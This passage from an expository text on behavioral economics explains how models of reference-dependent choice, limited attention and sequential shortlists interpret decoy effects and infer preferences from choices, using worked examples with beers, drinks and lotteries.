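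The criteria are much harder to recover than the ranking. Low price and high quality together explain why the decoy excludes the competitor but not the target, but low price alone explains it just as well. Any criterion works if it ranks the target at or above the decoy and the competitor below the decoy. The choices also don't reveal what the target or the competitor would exclude if it were the reference in another menu.

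If the buyer's choices satisfy WARP, the observer learns the ranking but nothing about references. Suppose a buyer ranks x above y above z and takes x whenever it is available. The full menu may have no reference, or z may be the reference and exclude y, which the buyer would not have taken anyway. The observer can identify references and their regions only when they cause a reversal, and then only in part.

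### Choices that the model cannot fit

Each basic way of refuting the model needs only three or four menus. Three pairs can show a cycle. A person who chooses the middle beer from all three, after rejecting it in both pairs that include it, also refutes the model in three menus. Showing that one option both helps and hurts another takes four menus and four options.

Kıbrıs and colleagues trace the experimental evidence for cycles back to Kenneth May's 1954 work and cite several later studies that also found them. The model gives no ranking for a person who chooses in cycles, even if a decoy influences that person in the ordinary way. An observer could still apply the model to everyone else, but would then be inferring rankings from a selected group.

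Compromise effects cause a different problem, although the model can explain a single instance. If adding the $4 beer leads a buyer to switch from the $1.80 beer to the $2.60 one, the observer can treat the $4 beer as a reference for the $2.60 beer. But the $2.60 beer must then match or beat the $4 beer on every criterion, and its quality is lower. The observer has to use another criterion instead, such as whether a beer is rated at least 70, which the two more expensive beers satisfy and the cheapest does not. With four options in a row, even choosing the criterion freely is not enough, because if a person always leans towards the middle, the same extreme option helps a beer against one rival and hurts it against another, as Kıbrıs and colleagues show.

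The freedom to choose criteria also makes some experimental results less informative about the model than they seem. For example, Castillo used some decoys that were worse than both gambles. If people compare gambles by prize and probability, both gambles are in the decoy's region, so the decoy should have no effect. Castillo found a small shift, which counts against the model with those two criteria, but the general model permits others. The 68 subjects who followed the process explanation, however, behaved much as we would expect from the model, since that explanation also depends on one gamble beating the decoy and the other not.

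Repulsion is harder to interpret. When adding diluted grape Kool-Aid to the menu makes someone switch from normal grape to cherry, and their choices match the four-menu example, the model ranks normal grape above cherry, which seems right. But it also implies that cherry matches or beats diluted grape on every criterion, while normal grape is worse than diluted grape on at least one. It is hard to see what that criterion could be, since normal grape is the same drink at full strength. So the model can rank the options plausibly even when its explanation of the reversal is implausible.

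Careless choices can also look like reference effects. Each of the 40 reversals against the target that Huber and colleagues recorded fits the model if the decoy is a hidden reference for the competitor. An observer who sees only the choices has no reason to reject this reading, even though it is not sensible when the decoy is visibly a worse version of the target. Because the model does not allow for error, an accidental switch counts as evidence about the person's criteria.

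Finally, choice in the model depends only on the menu. Dean points out that such models do not easily explain the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once one owns it, because only ownership changes, not the options. The lottery tickets in Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou's experiment likewise changed what subjects owned but not the menu.

### Which option becomes the reference

The model specifies how a reference affects choice, but not which option will become one. An observer can infer the reference after seeing a reversal, but cannot tell in advance whether a new menu has one. Predictions about new menus come only from the axioms, which are not much help to a shop that wants to know whether a particular beer will act as a decoy.

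*Aspiration-based Reference Dependence* (Souza, 2020), a master's thesis that Riella co-supervised, adds a rule for selecting the reference. The person first identifies the best of everything in view, including things they cannot have, which Souza calls an aspiration. If it is available, they take it. If not, the available option most similar to it becomes the reference, and the person maximizes utility within the region that the aspiration and the reference together define. In one of Souza's examples, a family whose income has fallen first looks for an affordable set of purchases that resembles its old one. The family then uses that set as a standard and may choose something quite different and better.

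Under this rule, choices in Souza's model satisfy WARP and reveal the ranking when everything the buyer sees is available. The four-menu example can therefore arise only if the buyer also sees something unavailable, such as a fine beer that is out of stock. Even the choice between the target and the competitor may then depend on that beer, so an observer would need to know what else the buyer could see to infer a ranking from pairs.

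### A seller who can add decoys

In *Theory of Product Differentiation in the presence of the Attraction Effect*, Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2011) apply their model to a monopolist that sells versions of a product that differ in quality. The monopolist cannot tell customers apart, so it must design the range so that each type of customer willingly buys the version meant for them. Economists call these requirements incentive compatibility constraints. They find that the attraction effect may allow the monopolist to overcome some of these constraints. The outcome then moves towards the efficient one, in which the monopolist captures the whole surplus, the difference between what the products are worth to customers and what they cost to make.

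In an invented example, a firm can make two versions of a product and has three keen customers for every ordinary one.

| Version | Cost to make | Worth to an ordinary customer | Worth to a keen customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $10 | $50 | $70 |
| Premium | $30 | $55 | $100 |

The firm would like to charge $50 for the standard version and $100 for the premium one. But a keen customer would then buy the standard version and come out $20 ahead. To sell both versions as intended, the firm has to cut the premium price to $80, and it makes a profit of $190 on every four customers. It would make $210 by selling only the premium version at $100. The ordinary customer then buys nothing, and the keen customers pay what the product is worth to them.

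Now the firm adds a decoy, slightly worse than the premium version and priced at $110. The premium version beats the decoy on both price and quality, while the standard version beats it only on price. Suppose the decoy becomes the reference for two of the three keen customers, and everyone still considers leaving without buying. The firm can then offer the standard version at $50 and the premium one at $100. The two susceptible customers buy premium, while the third keen customer and the ordinary customer buy standard. The firm's profit rises to $220, and the third keen customer gains $20.

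If only one of the three keen customers were susceptible, the same range would earn $190, so the firm would sell only the premium version. A larger number of susceptible customers can therefore raise profit, total surplus and the surplus of consumers as a group, as Ok and colleagues point out. In this example, all of the consumers' gain goes to someone the decoy does not influence. The two susceptible customers pay $100 for the premium version, although in a choice between the two real products at these prices, each would have taken the standard version and kept $20 of value.

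## Kıbrıs, Masatlioglu and Suleymanov: the most noticeable option as reference point

Kıbrıs and colleagues propose that the most noticeable option on a menu becomes the reference. The model of Ok and colleagues does not predict which option this will be. Kıbrıs and colleagues also allow people to choose the reference option itself, which Ok and colleagues rule out. One model in their family reverses the conclusion about the four-menu example, and another cannot fit the example.

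### A ranking by noticeability

Kıbrıs and colleagues show that if a theory allows any option to be the reference, no record of choices could refute it. Every choice fits the theory if we assume that the chosen option was the reference and that every option looks best when it is the reference.

Their own model has two ingredients. A conspicuity ranking orders all the options from most to least noticeable, without ties, and the highest-ranked option on a menu S becomes its reference, r(S). The person also has a separate utility function for each possible reference. Write u(a | ρ) for the utility of option a when the reference is ρ. Then

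c(S) = the option a in S with the highest u(a | r(S)).

For example, someone who sorts airline tickets by price may judge the others against the cheapest, which appears first. Another shopper may first notice the largest or most colourful package, even though packaging doesn't affect the product's worth. The ranking of options by how noticeable they are differs between people, and the observer doesn't see it. But each person's ranking is fixed, and most of what an observer can infer from the model depends on this. If the decoy is the most noticeable of three beers, it is also the more noticeable in any pair that includes it.

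### The Single Reversal axiom

An option causes a reversal in a menu if the person does not choose it but removing it changes the choice. In this model, only the reference point can cause a reversal. If any other unchosen option is removed, the person still maximizes the same utility function and the option that maximized it is still available, so the choice does not change.

An option that causes a reversal in a menu is therefore more noticeable than every other option in that menu. This gives the *Single Reversal* axiom: if x causes a reversal in some menu that contains y, then y causes no reversal in any menu that contains x.

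Kıbrıs and colleagues prove that the axiom is also sufficient, by constructing both ingredients of the model from the choices. Say that x outranks y if x causes a reversal in some menu that contains y. By the axiom, two options never outrank each other. The main step is to show that if x outranks y, and y outranks z, then x outranks z. They combine the menu in which x causes a reversal with the one in which y does, and use the choice from the combined menu to find a menu containing x and z in which x causes a reversal. The ranking may leave some pairs of options uncompared, but it can be completed in any way, and the completed ranking gives every menu a reference.

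The utility function for a reference ρ ranks a above b if the person takes a from a menu that contains b and has ρ as its reference. These rankings would conflict if the person took a from one such menu and b from another, when both menus contained a and b. This cannot happen because ρ is also the reference for the two menus combined, so removing unchosen options to get back to either menu cannot change the choice. If the person takes a from the combined menu, they must also take a from the second menu, where they actually took b. Any other choice from the combined menu leads to a similar contradiction. A similar argument rules out longer cycles.

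With three options, the axiom excludes only the records in which the person takes from the full menu an option that loses to both of the others in pairs. An example is

c(x,y,z) = y, c(x,y) = x, c(y,z) = z, c(x,z) = x.

This leaves 18 of the 24 choice functions, compared with 12 for Ok and colleagues' model and 6 for WARP. The six that this model permits but Ok and colleagues' model excludes are those in which the choices from pairs form a cycle.

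Satisfying the axiom is not evidence that noticeability drives a person's choices. Doron Ravid and Kai Steverson characterize a model of temptation, in which a person weighs the value of each option against the effort of resisting the most tempting one. Kıbrıs and colleagues show that this model permits exactly the same choices as theirs. An observer would need other evidence, such as where people look, to tell the two models apart.

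### Compromises, decoys and cycles

Kıbrıs and colleagues illustrate the model with three imaginary people. Their first example, adapted here to beer, is a buyer who always favours middle options. The shop sells beers at $1.80, $2.60, $4 and $6, and quality rises with price. This buyer finds more expensive beers more noticeable. With the $6 beer as the reference, the buyer ranks the $4 beer first, then the $2.60, $6 and $1.80 beers. With the $4 beer as the reference, the order is $2.60, $4, $1.80. With the $2.60 beer as the reference, the buyer prefers the $1.80 beer to it.

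| Beers on the menu | Reference | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| $1.80, $2.60 | $2.60 | $1.80 |
| $2.60, $4 | $4 | $2.60 |
| $1.80, $2.60, $4 | $4 | $2.60 |
| $1.80, $2.60, $6 | $6 | $2.60 |
| $1.80, $4, $6 | $6 | $4 |
| $2.60, $4, $6 | $6 | $4 |

The buyer takes the middle beer from every menu of three. Ok and colleagues' model cannot fit this pattern.

The second example has two decoys, x′ for x and y′ for y. Suppose that y′ is the most noticeable option, followed by x′, y and x, and that the person prefers x to y only when x′ is the reference. They choose y from x and y alone, switch to x when x′ joins the menu, and return to y when y′ joins as well.

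The third person chooses in a cycle among tea, coffee and cocoa. Cocoa is the most noticeable, then tea, then coffee. When cocoa is the reference, the person ranks coffee first, cocoa second and tea third. When tea is the reference, they rank tea above coffee. They therefore choose tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea, and they choose coffee when all three are available.

### Loss aversion with a new reference

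The utility functions in these examples were free to take any form that produces the desired choices. A more demanding test is to use one that economists already work with. In 1991, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed a utility function in which people judge each attribute of an option against a reference and give losses more weight than gains. Critics objected that it could not explain the attraction and compromise effects. Kıbrıs and colleagues find that it can explain both if the most noticeable option is the reference.

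In their illustration, the target scores 9 on one attribute and 20 on the other, and the competitor scores 20 and 11. Any third option is the most noticeable, followed by the competitor and then the target. An option's value is the sum of its gains relative to the reference point, minus twice the sum of its losses.

| Third option | Reference | Value of target | Value of competitor | Value of third option |
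|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Competitor | −13 | 0 | – |
| Decoy scoring 5 and 15 | Decoy | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Extreme option scoring 3 and 22 | Extreme option | 2 | −5 | 0 |

In the pair, the target trails by 11 points on the first attribute, which count double, and leads by only 9 on the second, so the person chooses the competitor. When the decoy is the reference, both options are ahead of it on the first attribute, so the 11 points count only once. On the second attribute, the competitor scores 11 and the decoy 15, and this 4-point loss counts double, so the person switches to the target. The extreme option has a similar effect, with the target then in the middle.

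Whether the person switches to the target depends on the decoy's position. A decoy scoring 5 and 12 is also worse than the target in both respects and better than the competitor in one, but it leaves the target with 12 and the competitor with 13, so the person does not switch. The person also does not switch when the third option is worse than the competitor in both respects.

The model's predictions depend on the rule for choosing the reference as well as on the utility function. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that people judge outcomes against what they expect to get. In one version of their theory, the reference must be the option the person ends up choosing, and choices without risk then satisfy WARP. Kıbrıs and colleagues keep Kőszegi and Rabin's utility function but make the most noticeable option the reference, and the resulting model produces both context effects.

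This explanation works only if the added option is the most noticeable on the menu, and the model does not explain why an inferior beer would be. If the competitor stood out more, adding the decoy would not change the reference or make the person switch to the target. The ranking could also depend on the display, which might explain why Frederick and colleagues found an attraction effect with percentages but not with wheels. But an observer who allows a new, unobserved ranking for each display can explain almost any such difference after the fact. Because the ranking is fixed, the model also cannot describe a person who notices different options on different days. Kibris, Masatlioglu and Suleymanov (2024) later let chance determine the reference in *A Random Reference Model*.

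### What the choices reveal in the general model

An observer can identify x as more noticeable than y only if x causes a reversal in some menu that contains both. If a person's choices satisfy WARP, the observer therefore learns nothing about which options that person finds more noticeable. Once z has caused a reversal in a menu, the observer knows that z is also the reference in every subset of that menu that contains z. With z as the reference, the person prefers what they choose from each of these subsets to everything else in it.

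In the cycle of hot drinks, removing cocoa from the full menu changes the choice from coffee to tea, so cocoa is the most noticeable of the three. With cocoa as the reference, the person ranks coffee above cocoa and cocoa above tea. We can't tell whether tea or coffee is more noticeable, because the person could choose tea over coffee with either as the reference.

In the four-menu example, the buyer takes x from the full menu and from {x,z}, but y from {x,y} and {y,z}. Removing z from the full menu changes the choice from x to y, so z is the most noticeable option. With z as the reference, the buyer ranks x above y and y above z. In the pair {x,y}, the reference is either x or y, and with that reference the buyer ranks y above x. The loss-averse person makes these same choices when the decoy scores 5 and 15. Treating one of the two comparisons of x and y as an error would be arbitrary, because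 in each case the person maximizes the utility function for the current reference point.

The general model therefore doesn't give a ranking of options that is independent of the reference point. The buyer acts as if they had different preferences under each reference point, and their choices don't show which preferences an observer should use to judge what is better for them.

### One utility function with psychological constraints

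To recover a single ranking, Kıbrıs and colleagues use an idea that Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok had developed for people who start out owning something. The person has one utility function u, and the reference affects only which options they find acceptable. The set of options that a reference ρ leaves acceptable is its psychological constraint, Q(ρ). It may be any set that contains ρ itself. The person then chooses

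c(S) = the option in S ∩ Q(r(S)) with the highest u.

This is a special case of the general model. When ρ is the reference, one can give every option outside Q(ρ) a lower utility than any acceptable option and leave the other utilities unchanged.

The observer now has to work out whether a person rejected an option because it was worse or because the reference made it unacceptable. Kıbrıs and colleagues show that x ranks above y if there are an option z and two menus T and S, where S contains T and T contains x, y and z, such that

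- z causes a reversal in S,
- c(y,z) = y, and
- c(T) = x.

Since z causes a reversal in S, it is the reference in S, in T and in {y,z}. The person chooses y from {y,z}, so y is acceptable when z is the reference. The person could therefore have chosen y from T but chose x, which shows that x ranks above y. An observer can link such comparisons, so if x ranks above y and y above w, x also ranks above w. The observer can't identify any other comparisons.

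The *Consistency* axiom ensures that these comparisons don't form a cycle. It requires every set S to have a best member x in the following sense. If a menu T contains x and z, z causes a reversal in T or in a larger menu, and the person chooses x from {x,z}, then the choice from T must be either x or something outside S. The person therefore never chooses another member of S over x when the observer knows that the reference point leaves x acceptable. Together, Single Reversal and Consistency are necessary and sufficient for the model with constraints.

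The buyer who leans towards the middle violates Consistency, because no reference-free ranking of the $2.60 and $4 beers fits these choices. The $4 beer cannot be the better of the two, because it is acceptable by definition when it is the reference, yet the buyer takes the $2.60 beer. The $2.60 beer cannot be better either. It is acceptable when the $6 beer is the reference, since the buyer takes it over the $6 one, yet the buyer takes the $4 beer when all three are on the menu. This conflict can arise only with more than three options, because with three, Consistency excludes nothing that Single Reversal permits.

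In this model, perfectly consistent choices don't identify any part of the preference ranking. A person who finds every option acceptable always takes the best one, while a person who finds only the reference acceptable always takes the most noticeable one. Both satisfy WARP, and as Kıbrıs and colleagues point out, an observer cannot tell them apart. A shopper who always buys the beer with the brightest label may therefore look as rational as one who always buys the beer they like best. Only a choice reversal lets the observer separate what a person notices from what they prefer.

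### The verdict on the four-menu example

Kıbrıs and colleagues apply the model with constraints to the four-menu example. Because removing z changes the choice, z must be the reference in the full menu, and therefore also in {x,z} and {y,z}. The buyer takes x from {x,z} and y from {y,z}, so both are acceptable when z is the reference, and both are better than z. In the full menu, the buyer could have had either x or y and took x, so the ranking is x above y above z.

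In the pair {x,y}, the buyer takes y even though x is better. This can happen only if y is the reference point and makes x unacceptable. The order of noticeability is therefore z, y, x, the reverse of the order of preference.

In the beer example, the buyer prefers the cheap beer. When only two beers are on the shelf, the better-rated one is the most noticeable, and it makes the cheap beer's rating of 50 seem too low to accept. When the decoy is added, it becomes the most noticeable, and neither of the other beers seems unacceptable beside it. The observer should therefore trust the choice from three and discount the choice from the pair. Ok and colleagues' assumptions lead to the opposite conclusion.

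The two models differ on whether the decoy is the reference point when the buyer chooses between the competitor and the decoy. Kıbrıs and colleagues assume it is, because it is still the most noticeable option. Since the buyer takes the competitor, the competitor must be acceptable when the decoy is the reference. In Ok and colleagues' model, the decoy makes the competitor unacceptable in the full menu but is not the reference in this pair. Both models predict the same choice from {y,z}, so observing that choice cannot distinguish them.

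The model with constraints sometimes leads to conclusions that are hard to believe. If a drinker switches from normal grape Kool-Aid to cherry when diluted grape is added, and their choices match the four-menu example, the model implies that they really like cherry better and that normal grape makes cherry unacceptable when only those two are offered. It seems more likely that the diluted drink put them off grape.

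### Ordered constraints

The model does not restrict how the constraints of different references relate to each other. In the four-menu example, the decoy is more noticeable than the competitor but excludes less. Kıbrıs and colleagues also consider a version in which a more noticeable reference is always at least as restrictive as a less noticeable one. If option a is more noticeable than option b, every option that is acceptable when a is the reference must also be acceptable when b is.

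They give the example of a consumer who notices the cheapest product first and refuses to spend more than a fixed amount above its price. Suppose a buyer prefers better beer but will pay at most $1.50 more than the cheapest one. When the shop offers beers at $1.80, $2.60 and $4, the limit is $3.30 and the buyer takes the $2.60 beer. If the $1.80 beer sells out, the limit rises to $4.10 and the buyer takes the $4 beer. Offered only the $1.80 and $4 beers, the buyer takes the $1.80 beer. Since the buyer also chooses the $2.60 beer over the $1.80 one, the choices from pairs form a cycle, even though the buyer has an ordinary ranking by quality.

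Ordering the constraints gives the observer another rule for inferring preferences. If a person takes x from a menu that also contains y, but takes y when further options are added, x ranks above y. The reference in the larger menu is at least as noticeable as the one in the smaller menu, and it leaves y acceptable. So y is also acceptable in the smaller menu, where the person chose x instead. In the beer shop, when the cheapest beer is gone, the buyer takes the $4 beer over the $2.60 one, so the $4 beer ranks higher.

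The two rules contradict each other in the four-menu example. The buyer takes y from {x,y} and x from the full menu, so the new rule ranks y above x. But z is the reference in the full menu and leaves y acceptable, so the earlier rule ranks x above y. An *Acyclicity* axiom requires that the two rules' comparisons, taken together, never form a cycle. Kıbrıs and colleagues prove that this axiom and Single Reversal are necessary and sufficient for the version with ordered constraints. The four-menu example violates Acyclicity, so this version cannot explain it.

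The choice between the competitor and the decoy therefore matters a great deal. Suppose an observer knows only that a person took the target from the full menu and the competitor from the pair of target and competitor, as in Huber and colleagues' 69 reversals in the target's favour. By Single Reversal, the person must take the target over the decoy, but could take either option from the pair of competitor and decoy. The possible conclusions are as follows.

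| Version of the model | Person takes competitor over decoy | Person takes decoy over competitor |
|---|---|---|
| General | Target above competitor when the decoy is the reference, below it in the pair | Target above competitor when the decoy is the reference, below it in the pair |
| With constraints | Target above competitor above decoy | Target above decoy, with the competitor's place left open |
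| With ordered constraints | The choices do not fit | Competitor above target above decoy |

The middle column is the four-menu example. The right-hand column contains a cycle, which Ok and colleagues' model excludes. An observer who doesn't know how the students would choose between the competitor and the decoy cannot use the model with constraints to rank the target against the competitor, even if all 69 reversals were deliberate.

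### References for risk and time

Lim (2021), in *Ordered Reference Dependent Choice*, develops much the same general model from a different axiom. The axiom requires every menu to contain an option, the reference, such that the person's choices from that menu and from all smaller menus drawn from it that include the reference satisfy WARP. When the number of options is finite and the person chooses exactly one from each menu, this is equivalent to Single Reversal. Lim's version also covers ties and infinite sets of options, so it can be applied to lotteries and dated payments.

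In Lim's model, the reference for lotteries is the safest option available, and a safer reference makes the person more averse to risk. This explains a pattern Maurice Allais identified. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of $4,000 at 1. If people maximize expected utility, the first choice requires the utility of $3,000 to be above 0.8, and the second requires it to be below 0.8. No single utility function allows both, but in Lim's model the person uses a more risk-averse one when a certain prize is available.

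Lim links such choices to violations of WARP. Standard theory also assumes independence, the rule that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one a person prefers. Allais's pattern violates this rule. In Lim's model for risk, a person always satisfies WARP if and only if they always satisfy independence. Someone who chooses as Allais described must therefore also violate WARP in some set of menus, perhaps by switching to a safer lottery when the menu gains an even safer one that they don't choose.

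For dated payments, the reference is the earliest payment on the menu, and an earlier reference can make the person less patient. Someone might prefer $20 in four days to $18 in three, but prefer $18 today to $20 tomorrow. If the first menu also offers $15 today, the person may switch from the $20 to the $18. This switch has the same form as the attraction effect, but the $15 is not a decoy because it arrives sooner than the other payments. The observer can identify the reference from the dates on the menu instead of inferring it from a reversal.

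## Limited attention and shortlists: options that are never considered

In another family of models, the person has one fixed ranking, and the menu affects only which options they compare. These options form the consideration set, written Γ(S) for menu S, and the person chooses the highest-ranked option in it. The psychological constraints of Kıbrıs and colleagues work similarly, but the reference point determines which options are acceptable.

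The observer sees neither the ranking nor the consideration sets, so the conclusions depend on what we assume about how Γ changes from one menu to another. Two plausible restrictions on Γ lead to different conclusions about the four-menu example.

### Removing an option that nobody noticed

The only restriction that Masatlioglu and colleagues impose is the one behind their example of the shop with two aisles. In symbols,

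Γ(S without a) = Γ(S) whenever a is not in Γ(S).

They call a Γ with this property an attention filter. The property fits a shopper who overlooks some products, because someone who hasn't noticed a beer won't notice that it has sold out. It also fits a shopper who knows the whole range but decides in advance what is worth inspecting. Suppose this shopper inspects only a and b when a, b, c and d are for sale. If d sells out, the shopper has no reason to add c, which was available all along, or to drop a or b. Simple habits, such as looking only at the three cheapest suppliers, also satisfy the restriction. It may fail when the menu carries information, for example if a missing product makes the shopper wonder whether the others are out of date.

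As with the shopper, if removing b changes a person's choice from a to something else, the person must have considered b and preferred a. This gives the rule

a ranks above b if, for some menu T, c(T) = a and c(T without b) ≠ a.

The observer can also link these comparisons, so if a ranks above b and b above d, then a ranks above d. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that the choices identify no other comparisons. They take any complete ranking that agrees with the rule and assume that in every menu the person considers only the chosen option and everything ranked below it. This assumption reproduces all the choices. It also satisfies the definition of an attention filter, because removing an overlooked option never changes the choice. Every overlooked option ranks above the chosen one, and if removing it changed the choice, the rule would have ranked it below.

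In the four-menu example, removing z from the full menu changes the choice from x to y, so x ranks above z. The rule gives no other comparison, and y may rank first, second or last. The table gives one consistent explanation for each order of x and y.

| Menu | Choice | Considered, if the ranking is x, y, z | Considered, if the ranking is y, x, z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | x | x, y, z | x, z |
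| x, y | y | y | x, y |
| x, z | x | x, z | x, z |
| y, z | y | y, z | y, z |

In the first story, the buyer notices the cheap beer only when the decoy is next to it. In the second, the buyer prefers the better beer but looks only at the price range with the most beers, or at all the beers if there is a tie. Once the decoy is added, the two cheaper beers form the larger group, so the buyer never looks at the better beer. Masatlioglu and colleagues include looking only at the largest category among their examples of attention filters.

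The only comparison identified is target over decoy. It is not very informative, since anyone could make it from the price list, but it is hard to get wrong. When adding diluted grape Kool-Aid to the options makes a drinker switch from normal grape to cherry, the model implies only that the drinker prefers cherry to diluted grape.

### Evidence about attention

Observers can learn more from evidence of what people look at, such as eye-tracking data. If the buyer considered the competitor in the full menu and still took the target, x ranks above y. If the buyer considered the target in the pair and still took the competitor, y ranks above x. A buyer who did both would refute the model.

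Masatlioglu and colleagues also discuss the assumption that people always consider at least two options, which they think is reasonable when people overlook options only because there are so many. A person offered a pair then considers both, so choices from pairs reveal the whole ranking. In the four-menu example, the ranking is y, x, z, and the buyer overlooked the competitor in the full menu.

If an observer needs a complete ranking but has no such evidence, Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest keeping the identified comparisons fixed and using another method for the rest. One possible method is to pick the ranking that treats the fewest choices as mistakes. That doesn't help here, because the two rankings that tie for the fewest mistakes both put x above z.

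### Choices that would refute limited attention

Choices from the four menus alone cannot refute the model. With three options, the rule can only rank the option chosen from the full menu above one or both of the others, and these rankings never conflict. The model therefore fits all 24 choice functions, including the six that the general model of Kıbrıs and colleagues excludes. In those six, the person chooses an option from the full menu but rejects it in both of its pairs.

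Masatlioglu and colleagues explain that last pattern by suggesting that people search more thoroughly when a decision is hard. Suppose two beers are easy to find but hard to compare, and a third is hidden at the back of the shelf. A buyer who sees the first two can't decide, so he searches the whole shelf and finds the third, which is the best. If either of the first two is missing, he takes the other without searching. The model correctly ranks the hidden beer first, even though the buyer doesn't choose it when it is paired with either of the others.

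With four options, *Limited attention and models of choice* (2025) finds that the model still fits more than a third of all choice functions. A person's choices refute it only if their reversals contradict each other. For example, if someone chooses a from {a,b,d} but d once b is removed, the model implies that they prefer a to b. If they also choose b from {a,b,e} but e once a is removed, it implies that they prefer b to a, which contradicts the first preference.

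### Crowded menus

In the first story in the table, a buyer who notices the target among three beers can miss it among two. Lleras, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2017) rule this out in *When more is less*. They assume that products compete for attention, so a person who considers a product in a large menu also considers it in every smaller menu that contains it.

The buyer in the four-menu example chooses x from the full menu and so must have considered it there. By the new assumption, the buyer also considers x in the pair {x,y}. Since the buyer chooses y from that pair, y ranks above x. More generally, if a person chooses a from a menu and b from a smaller menu that still contains a, then b ranks above a.

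It follows that the buyer overlooked the competitor in the full menu. Adding the decoy kept the buyer from considering this better-liked beer, which left the buyer worse off. But choices alone don't reveal where the decoy itself ranks. The buyer never chooses it when anything else is available, but that may be because the buyer never considers it, so it could still be the beer the buyer would like best.

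If a buyer's attention satisfies both restrictions, the first implies that the buyer prefers x to z, and the second implies that the buyer prefers y to x. The complete ranking is then y, x, z, which is also the ranking that Ok and colleagues' model gives. The two restrictions are compatible because the second story in the table satisfies both.

Whether either model describes a real decoy effect depends on how people see the options. Masatlioglu and colleagues cite an experiment by Donald Lehmann and Yigang Pan, which suggested that new products cause an attraction effect by changing what people consider. But the students in Huber and colleagues' experiment read a table that listed two or three beers, so it is hard to believe that many of them failed to see one, though they may have dismissed one without comparing it properly.

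Masatlioglu and colleagues give an example of a narrower version of limited consideration. A university department cannot read every application for a post, so it asks other departments to recommend their best student. It ignores a candidate from Michigan whenever Michigan rates another of its candidates higher. Attention of this kind satisfies both restrictions, but it fits neither of the table's stories and cannot produce the four-menu example. The buyer would have to ignore y in the full menu because x or z beats it. If x beats y, the buyer would also ignore y in {x,y}. If z beats y, the buyer would also ignore y in {y,z}. But the buyer chooses y from both pairs.

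### Shortlists

Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, study a procedure in which a person eliminates options in two rounds, using two criteria in a fixed order. Each criterion compares options in pairs. It may leave some pairs unranked, and its comparisons may form a cycle, but two options can never each beat the other. In the first round, the person removes every option that another option on the menu beats by the first criterion. From the resulting shortlist, the person chooses the one option that no other option on it beats by the second criterion.

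In one of their examples, an arbitrator chooses among three ways of dividing something. Division C is better for everyone than A, but the parties disagree about every other comparison. The arbitrator considers A fairer than B, and B fairer than C. The arbitrator first rules out any division that is worse for everyone than another available one, then picks the fairest of those left. When all three are available, this rules out A, and the arbitrator picks B over C. When only two are available, the arbitrator picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

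The method can therefore explain cycles, which Manzini and Mariotti regard as common. They cite an experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden in which 64% of subjects chose in a cycle at least once among just three options. Ok and colleagues' model excludes anyone who chooses in a cycle.

The shortlist method cannot explain the four-menu example. The buyer takes y from {x,y} and from {y,z}, so neither x nor z beats y by the first criterion, and y beats each of them by either the first criterion or the second. When all three beers are available, y therefore survives the first round, and x and z are each eliminated in that round or lose to y in the second. The buyer should take y but takes x. Manzini and Mariotti note that adding more criteria would not help.

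Two axioms characterize the method. *Expansion* requires that an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen from the two combined. The four-menu example violates it because y is chosen from {x,y} and {y,z} but not from the full menu, which combines them. *Weak WARP* requires that a person who chooses x from {x,y} and from a larger menu containing both options doesn't choose y from any menu in between. In Manzini and Mariotti's illustration, a diner who chooses steak when the only other dish is fish, and still chooses steak when the menu also has many pizzas, doesn't switch to fish when it has only a few pizzas.

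With three options, the axioms allow 12 choice functions, the same number that Ok and colleagues' model allows. Six of the functions the axioms allow satisfy WARP, and in the other six the choices from pairs form a cycle.

Adding a decoy can still cause a switch to the target, but only if the person would choose the decoy over the competitor in a pair. Suppose a person chooses the target x from the full menu but the competitor y from {x,y}, as in the 69 reversals in the target's favour among the students whom Huber and colleagues retested. Expansion then rules out choosing y over the decoy z, so the person takes z from {y,z}. It also rules out choosing z in both of its pairs, so the person takes x from {x,z}. Ok and colleagues' model instead predicts y from {y,z}, so offering the students only the competitor and the decoy would have distinguished between the two models. The shortlist prediction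 seems unlikely for most of them, since the decoy beer in the earlier example costs 40 cents less than the competitor but scores 30 points lower.

### Which criterion is the preference

Dutta and Horan (2013), in *Inferring Rationales from Choice*, work out what an observer can infer about each criterion. Suppose the person chooses x from the full menu, but in pairs chooses y over x, z over y and x over z. The first criterion must rank the decoy z above y and so eliminate y, because otherwise y would have remained and the person would not have chosen x. The first criterion cannot rank y above x, because the person chose x while y was available, so the second criterion must. Either criterion could rank x above z.

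Whether the person really prefers y to x then depends on what the criteria represent. Dutta and Horan describe a survey that forces people to name one product even when they have no preference. There the first criterion is the preference and the second only breaks ties, so the person has no preference between x and y. In another of their cases, the first criterion determines which products get attention and the second is the preference, so the person prefers y. We cannot tell from the choices alone which interpretation is correct.

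### Expectations as a shortlist

Freeman (2016), in *Preferred Personal Equilibrium and Simple Choices*, finds the same structure in Kőszegi and Rabin's theory of expectations as reference points. In the version Freeman studies, a person plans which option to take, and that plan becomes the reference point. A plan is credible if the person would still carry it out once it has become the reference point. The person picks the credible plan with the highest value when that plan is itself the reference point.

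Freeman proves that this version permits exactly the same choices as a shortlist method whose second criterion is a complete and transitive ranking. The first round removes any option that the person would abandon for another on the menu after planning to choose it. The second round ranks the options that remain.

One of his examples has three lotteries. The person starts with the face value of the money, adds gains relative to the reference, and subtracts three times the losses. These assumptions give the values below.

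| Lottery | Value if the person expects $1,000 | Value if the person expects this lottery |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 for certain | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% chance of $2,900 | 900 | 0 |
| 25% chance of $2,000, 25% chance of $4,100 | 1,050 | −262.5 |

For someone expecting $1,000, the second lottery has an average prize of $1,450, an average gain of $950 and an average loss of $500. Losses count three times, so its value is 1,450 + 950 − 3 × 500 = 900. This is less than 1,000, so when only the first two lotteries are available, the person can plan on the $1,000 and keep to that plan. Adding the third lottery makes the plan no longer credible, because the person would switch to that lottery for a value of 1,050. The plans to take the second or third lottery are both credible, and the person takes the second because it has the higher value.

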